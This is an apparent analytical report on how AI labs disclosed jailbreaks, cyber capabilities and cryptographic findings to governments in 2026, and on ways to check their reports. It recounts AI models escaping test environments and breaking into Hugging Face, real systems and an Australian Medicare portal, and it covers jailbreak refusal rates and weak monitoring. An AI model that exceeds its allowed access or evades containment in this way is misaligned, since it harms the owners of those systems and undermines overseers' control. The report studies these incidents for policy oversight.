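In April Anthropic had said Mythos Preview was too capable to release widely, but in June it said the abilities exposed by the jailbreak were minor. Sacks accused the company of abandoning its own standards. He wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

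The charge depends on whether the statements were about the same thing.

| Date | Subject | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Too dangerous for general release until better safeguards exist |
| May 22 | Safeguards across the industry | No developer's are strong enough for models of this kind |
| June 9 | The model beneath Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Could cause serious damage without safeguards |
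| June 9 | Fable 5's safeguards | "Robust enough for a general release" |
| June 12 | What the reported jailbreak exposed | A few minor, previously known flaws that other models can find |
| June 30 | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards | Better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws |

Anthropic repeated its warning about the underlying model three days before the ban and again on the day the controls ended. In April it had said that it hoped to offer such models to everyone eventually, on condition of progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). The June 12 statement was about a product that had those safeguards and one partial failure of them. A company can believe without contradiction that a model is dangerous, that its safeguards contain most of the danger, and that a particular failure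 was small.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones, and that the company had said so at launch. Anthropic relied on "defense in depth", a combination of imperfect protections that included monitoring and keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It claimed that these measures made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models", but did not claim that Mythos was harmless.

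Anthropic's position on safeguards did change. On May 22 it said that nobody's safeguards were good enough, and 18 days later it launched a model whose safeguards it said were. The change may have been justified. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards for months and had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and its test results are reasonable support. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, which was a reason for doubt, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in deciding that the safeguards were ready.

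The June 12 statement was also less complete than the June 30 one. Anthropic said on June 12 that the demonstration it had reviewed identified vulnerabilities, but didn't mention until June 30 that the model had also written exploit code. If even Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the omission didn't hide a serious danger. But the statement still left out the detail most likely to worry an official, while Anthropic was asking the public to believe that officials had overreacted.

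Anthropic's change of emphasis fits the earlier example in which a lab gains by stressing a model's power when officials trust its safeguards and loses when they don't. That makes the June claims worth checking, but it doesn't make them false. They were also easier to check than many of the April claims, because anyone with Amazon's report could run the same prompts on the models Anthropic had named.

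The April warning also contributed more directly to the ban. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic argued that its competitors' models could do everything Amazon had demonstrated. This did not address the concern of officials who classified models by their greatest ability, since jailbreaking a competitor's model could not expose abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic's description of Mythos, which AISI's tests had supported, therefore helped lead officials to restrict only Anthropic's models over a weakness that many models shared.

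### Who objected, and what the NSA lost

On June 14, security and technology executives wrote to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the ban. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures that evening, and the total approached 150 within days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the signatories included people from Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

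Many of the signers worked at companies that wanted to use the models, so they had an interest in the outcome. That interest is a weaker explanation for two of the signers listed by Fortune (2026): Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, and Bruce Schneier, who only weeks earlier had dismissed Anthropic's Glasswing project as public relations. Schneier could oppose the ban without believing the April claims. If Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, as he had argued, there was even less reason to single it out.

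Politicians objected too, for different reasons. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked what this "significant new application" of export law would mean for the rest of the industry. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that a country can be unplugged from infrastructure that others control. British politicians said the episode showed how much their country depended on American suppliers.

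The ban interrupted the NSA's work. Two people told Defense One that some analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who had corrected Warner's story said the NSA's red teams lost Mythos altogether, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, so the agency seems to have lost access because of the general shutdown rather than the order's terms.

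Officials who thought the government's networks needed hardening against Mythos took it away, at least for a while, from people who were using it to do that hardening. The NSA had other tools, and the June 26 clearance restored Mythos 5 to some federal agencies, but any testing that red teams postponed left weaknesses unfixed for longer.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter on June 30. In return, according to a Reuters report in techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address the models' security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

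Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The fix gives some support to the government's complaint that Amodei could have acted on June 12, though it took time to build and test and might not have been ready within hours or days. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic reported that CAISI's testers judged both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the old ones, its technical judgement was hard to reconcile with the ban, but the only public source for this is Anthropic.

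Anthropic set out its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- The company will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
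- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Much of this extended what Anthropic had been doing since its 2024 testing agreement, so the company gave up less than the length of the list suggests. The difference was that Anthropic now had to worry that the government would remove its best models from the market if the company stopped cooperating, even though the executive order describes early access as voluntary. Bove points out that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and that investors would not welcome the risk of another sudden shutdown. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle even if it thought the government was wrong.

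The settlement did not define the government's power to block models. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. The June 30 letter created no such process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that they illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He contrasted the ban on Anthropic's models with the same department's permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China.

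### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to compare jailbreaks. Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Two of its four proposed measures describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
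| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could produce the same results. That low score should count heavily, because it hardly matters how easily people can find a jailbreak if it gives them nothing they couldn't already get.

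The proposal does not specify how to combine the scores, and simple averaging would work badly. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 10. A well-known trick that produces harmless code might score 1, 2, 9 and 8. A secret method that unlocks most of a model's hacking ability, but takes great skill, might score 9, 8, 2 and 1. Both average 5, but the trick is a nuisance, while the secret method could be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which has the skill and patience to use it. A better rule would put capability gain first and base the speed of the response on the other measures.

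Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do, so it changes over time. A jailbreak that is alarming in June may be trivial in December if every competitor has caught up. The lab with the strongest model will tend to get the highest scores, even if its safeguards are no worse than anyone else's. This seems right as a measure of danger, though it gives the leading lab another reason to argue that its competitors' models are nearly as capable.

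A shared scale would have given Amodei and the White House something more specific to argue about than whether the jailbreak was "narrow" or "serious", but it would not have made them agree. Labs would be grading failures in their own products, and some of the companies drafting the scale compete with one another, so an independent tester such as CAISI or AISI would need to check the scores. Someone would also have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model from sale. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and most governments would want to step in before then.

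### What other labs could learn

Several observers predicted that the ban would make labs less candid. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. An anonymous cyber law expert asked Bloomberg Government why any developer would cooperate if it thought the government's tests were inaccurate and could lead to such "aggressive action". Security experts told Axios that labs might also remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid being punished for them.

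Anthropic's experience gives labs reasons for caution. It had notified officials about the launch and let the government test Fable 5's safeguards, but this did not protect it from the export ban. It had also said publicly that its model was the best at hacking, and officials used Mythos's level as the threshold above which a model needed their attention. A competitor whose model was close to that threshold would have reason to describe it as slightly below. Two weeks later, OpenAI stressed the limits of GPT-5.6's hacking ability, although those limits may well have been real.

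The report that led to the ban came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have prevented the ban by keeping quiet. A lab that discovers a flaw in a product already on sale therefore has to consider that an outsider may report it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab faces a 10% chance of a ban if it reports a jailbreak together with a fix, and a 50% chance if it says nothing and an outsider reports the jailbreak. Silence then lowers the risk of a ban only if the chance of an outsider reporting the jailbreak is below 20%. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, many of them security researchers, that chance is probably much higher.

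By the same reasoning, a lab is better off saying nothing about a model that only its own staff can use, because outsiders are unlikely to expose it. The government most needs to hear about such models early, and the ban gave labs little reason to volunteer the information.

The predicted refusal to cooperate did not happen, at least in public. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 while the ban was still in force, and other large companies joined the White House's voluntary framework in August. A lab that saw what happened to Anthropic could reasonably conclude that refusing an official request was the most damaging choice. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." This may lead to more meetings and early access without more candour, because a lab can hand over the model officials ask for without disclosing others they don't know about.

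## Critical cyber risk findings and the encryption warnings, July to December 2026

### OpenAI's finding about Astra

On August 7, 2026, five weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the highest level of hacking risk in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this "Critical" level in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

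OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra met either condition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which first reported the news, quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution over biology in 2025. With Astra, it isolated the model more strictly, monitored it whenever it worked as an agent, and stopped any internal work on it that did not meet the new security rules. It also said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

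OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, but for a different reason. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause followed that incident. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had trouble containing its models than that Astra was exceptionally dangerous.

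Other delays lasted longer. OpenAI disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. It restarted a large run on August 28. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the monitors was false. A lab that only wanted publicity for a strong model could have gotten it with less delay and computing power, though OpenAI is the only source for how much of each these measures required.

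By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a well-defended operating system.

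Astra's browser attack included a sandbox escape, which Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test of Mythos Preview, so Astra seems to have done something harder. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-defended systems, and the company described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so readers have to trust it about the rest. They will be able to check part of the evidence once the browser's maintainers have dealt with the two new flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to them.

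On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking functions.

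The case for releasing Astra so soon depended on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have nearly a 60% chance of getting at least one past the model. Filters outside the model and checks on risky accounts should stop some of these attempts, so the refusal rate understates the overall protection.

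Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI released Astra. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI, which claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, so the Pentagon was evidently not ranking suppliers by how dangerous their models were.

### Investors as a second audience

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. METR, an independent evaluator, later reviewed Anthropic's evidence about the risk from its models. The two companies' statements are compatible because they concern different models and different failures. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, but they had not broken out of a sandbox; their test environment had internet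 access by mistake.

Both companies were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Investors may welcome news of a powerful model but also have reason to fear a long delay or another ban like the one in June.

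The earlier example can be extended to include investors. In that example, a lab gained 10 per unit of believed capability and lost 40(1 − s) to restrictions, where s is the government's trust in its safeguards. The lab therefore benefited from overstating capability when s was above 0.75. If investors also reward capability and this raises the gain from 10 to 15, the threshold falls to 0.625, so a lab at s = 0.7 that would have understated its model's capability now overstates it. But if a ban would also hurt the share price, and this raises the 40 to 60, the threshold returns to 0.75.

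Investors could therefore push a lab's claims about capability in either direction, but they more clearly give it a reason to overstate how safe its model is. When restrictions cost 60 instead of 40, each rise of 0.1 in trust is worth 6 per unit of capability instead of 4. Investors would have wanted to hear Anthropic's assurance that it did not need to pause, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence for it. OpenAI's announcement was less welcome because it disclosed delays, though it also advertised a formidable product. American securities law gives a company about to sell shares some reason to be accurate, because investors can sue over misleading statements.

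Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more would have followed without a pause. He thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

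### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

By November the doubts had spread to both Anthropic and OpenAI. On the 24th, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

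OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. In Axios's account, neither company disputed that it had such models. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company can't sell its best product, so they have little financial reason to invent these fears. But "many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and an employee's opinion that a model is unsafe is weaker evidence than a test result.

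Anthropic was right that an internal model can be dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and a foreign state could try to steal an unreleased model. Internal use is also harder for the agencies to oversee than a release, because the NSA's vetting depends on labs submitting their models.

### The HAWK attack

Some of the abilities that most worried the government were in mathematics. On July 28 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. The more serious attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The model worked for about 60 hours,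 according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and Anthropic put the cost at about $100,000.

The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. An attacker who can carry out a million billion steps a second would take about ten million billion years to break a key with 128 bits of strength, but about five hours to break one with 64 bits.

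Outsiders could check the result without trusting Anthropic. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. Anyone with the code can check whether the attack recovers secret keys and signs messages of their choosing. PostQuantum.com later reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. The designers had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that it worked.

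The second result was harder to verify. It sped up an existing attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The simplified version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the ten in full 128-bit AES. Green notes that a computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could show what its model could do without putting anyone at risk. A lab that breaks a system people rely on can't safely publish the proof, so outsiders have to trust what the lab and the government say.

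### The weaknesses the labs did not publish

VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics of attacking encryption that people use. According to him, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

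The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the change. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto (2026) quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

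The urgent advice is consistent with the calm assessment, because upgrades are slow and spies can save encrypted messages to read later. The NSA's advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages. Suppose a network takes three years to upgrade and its messages must stay secret for ten. Some of those messages are at risk if anyone learns to break the old encryption within the next thirteen years.

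Neither the government nor the labs named the affected systems, so outsiders had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues available by December 4. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curve encryption, which protect most of the web, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

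Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers might call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^100 steps, but the attacker in the HAWK example would still need about 40 million years to complete it. The rumour could therefore be true even if nobody is close to reading anyone's messages.

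Anthropic added to the confusion on November 30 by publishing research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in the standards. Soghoian notes that the statement seems to refer to the published papers and does not address the secret findings.

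On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a statement to clear up the confusion. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics protecting the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of an effort with the administration to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The White House circulated the statement with another from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

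The official statements establish that the weaknesses exist and that the labs reported them. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Its severity is unclear because everyone who has seen the evidence either is bound to secrecy or has an interest in preventing panic. Despite their reassurances, the labs probably do not consider the weakness trivial, because they are rushing an expensive upgrade. They said they would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems moving sooner.

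Accounts of the timing differ. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) dates Anthropic's finding to October and says OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. It summarises a *New York Times* report based on unnamed sources. VandeHei says the private talks began in the summer. Both accounts could be right if the labs first reported general progress and only later a specific weakness. The companies refused to publish exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how promptly they reported.

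### The reported request to pause

On December 3 the *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request, but attributed it to the Trump administration and wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. The two reports support each other, though they may rely on some of the same sources.

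In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed the NSA's reported request nor announced a pause. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interprets the statement as resisting limits on their research, because the companies stressed that American labs were "not the only research labs". But they also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Those steps would meet part of the request whether or not the companies had agreed to it.

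On December 8, the NSA denied to Axios that it was slowing technology. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presents this as a response to the reports about encryption research. But the denial left open whether the agency had asked anyone to pause. A request of some kind therefore remains likely, though its terms and the labs' answers are unconfirmed.

The NSA's motives are also harder to judge than those of an agency that only protects networks, because the NSA breaks foreign codes too and could benefit from a weakness known only to itself and a few labs. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information can answer that. The NSA's public warning is evidence that it did not want to keep the weaknesses for its own use, because the warning encourages everyone, including foreign governments, to adopt stronger encryption.

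### Whether a pause would help

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that repeated attacks are how cryptographers learn which systems to trust, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she did not think the findings showed current encryption was failing. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument is also the standard view among cryptographers. HAWK is a good example, since the attack came before anyone depended on the scheme.

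According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worried instead that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption itself. If that happened, American research would have given China an attack it might otherwise have taken years to find.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely a rival is to find the weakness by itself and how likely it is to steal it from a lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival has a 20% chance of finding it over the next year and a 10% chance of stealing it. A pause that prevented theft altogether would cut the rival's overall chance of getting the weakness from 28% to 20%. But if continued research helped defenders replace the vulnerable encryption in six months instead of twelve, the rival's chance of getting the weakness before the replacement was finished would fall to about 15%. A real pause would reduce the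 risk by less than this example suggests, because the labs already hold results worth stealing.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research that finds a weakness in the first place, and for research that tests the standards meant to replace the old ones. Once defenders know they must replace a system, turning a partial weakness into a practical attack helps them less, although it may show which systems to replace first. A practical attack would help a thief a great deal. The labs could therefore accept limits on that later work and still continue most of the research she wants to protect. They have said they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

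## Evidence of withheld findings, and ways to check what labs report

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the encryption weaknesses, but outsiders don't know how long they waited or what they left out. A lab can fail to inform an agency in several ways, and each requires different evidence, but critics often treat gaps like these as lies.

| Fault | What the lab does | Evidence that would show it | Honest explanation to rule out |
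|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Tells the agency something its own records contradict | Internal results dated before the statement | The person speaking had not seen the results |
| Selective disclosure | Tells the truth but omits findings that would change the agency's view | A complete log of tests to compare with the report | Publishing the findings would help attackers or competitors |
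| Weak elicitation | Accurately reports a low score from a half-hearted test | A much higher score from the same model in a better test | Nobody yet knew the better method |
| Delay | Reports truthfully and fully, but too late | The dates when staff found the problem and when they told the agency | The lab had not noticed the problem, or was still checking it |

Proving that a lab meant to influence an agency would require further evidence, such as internal messages or a pattern of withholding unfavorable findings only when a contract or release depended on them.

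### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest evidence about selective disclosure comes from Anthropic, because it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compare its public documents with private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR's reviewers read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

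Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report was therefore selective in effect, though Anthropic may have had a good reason for the omissions, since an example of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but let METR publish the criticism uncut, which a company determined to hide weak monitoring probably would not have done. No public source establishes whether CAISI or the NSA has read the private version.

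It is less clear whether Anthropic withheld a finding about how much AI was speeding up its own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

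The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. If the company privately thought there was, for example, a 40% chance that the figure was above 2, a reader who took "not yet" as settled would have been badly misinformed. The uncertainty also mattered for the company's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

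Anthropic disclosed other problems late because it had not looked hard enough for them. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across this set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The government and the public learned of the January incident about eight months after it happened, but Anthropic itself did not know about it for most of that time.

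ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) picks out a similar case. Anthropic revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An official who had relied on the earlier assessment would have been too reassured, but so was Anthropic.

Anthropic's letter to Congress about the hacking incidents described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the test environment, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the letter among the company's failings, and Dario Amodei accepted that it could have been handled better. The letter gave lawmakers a favourable interpretation with too much confidence, but calling it a false statement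 would require evidence that its writers believed something else at the time.

Anthropic has also volunteered embarrassing facts about itself. Its August report disclosed that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for this, presuming that it left out nothing worse, as readers of the public version also have to presume.

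### The OpenAI dismissals and the Medicare breach

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

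The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it ought to know. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. In the Associated Press's reporting, neither side identifies a dangerous capability that OpenAI kept from an agency. The dismissals may still make such concealment easier, because employees who have seen three colleagues lose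 their jobs will be more hesitant to answer an evaluator's questions.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June.

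How bad the delay was depends on when OpenAI found out about the breach. If staff knew in June, they left a foreign government unaware for about three months that someone had entered its system. If they found out in September, they reported it quickly but had been monitoring their agents badly. No public evidence connects the delay to OpenAI's releases, and the dates would fit an investigation that took all summer. But news of a breach would have been unwelcome in June and July, when American officials were deciding how widely the company could release GPT-5.6, and in early September, when it launched Astra.

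None of these cases shows that a lab hid a finding to influence an agency, although Anthropic's omissions and OpenAI's silence towards Australia did favour the companies. This is only moderately reassuring, because successful concealment would leave little for outsiders to find. Most of the evidence above is public because a lab disclosed it or gave an evaluator access, so a lab that gave nobody access would appear to have hidden less.

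### What labs tell courts, customers and investors

Officials can also compare what a lab tells different audiences. Anthropic told the Pentagon, and later the courts, that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. It told customers that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for general release. These claims don't conflict, because one is about reliability and the other is about safeguards. Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed do conflict slightly, because it disclosed more uncertainty to one audience than to the other.

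Investors have a stronger claim to the facts than the public does. Anthropic filed a share prospectus in October, before going public in November. Fortune reported from a November filing that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. The filing is consistent with that position, because total spending commitments don't reveal how much computing goes into training the next model. Still, securities law led the company to disclose a large figure about computing, a subject it treats as sensitive.

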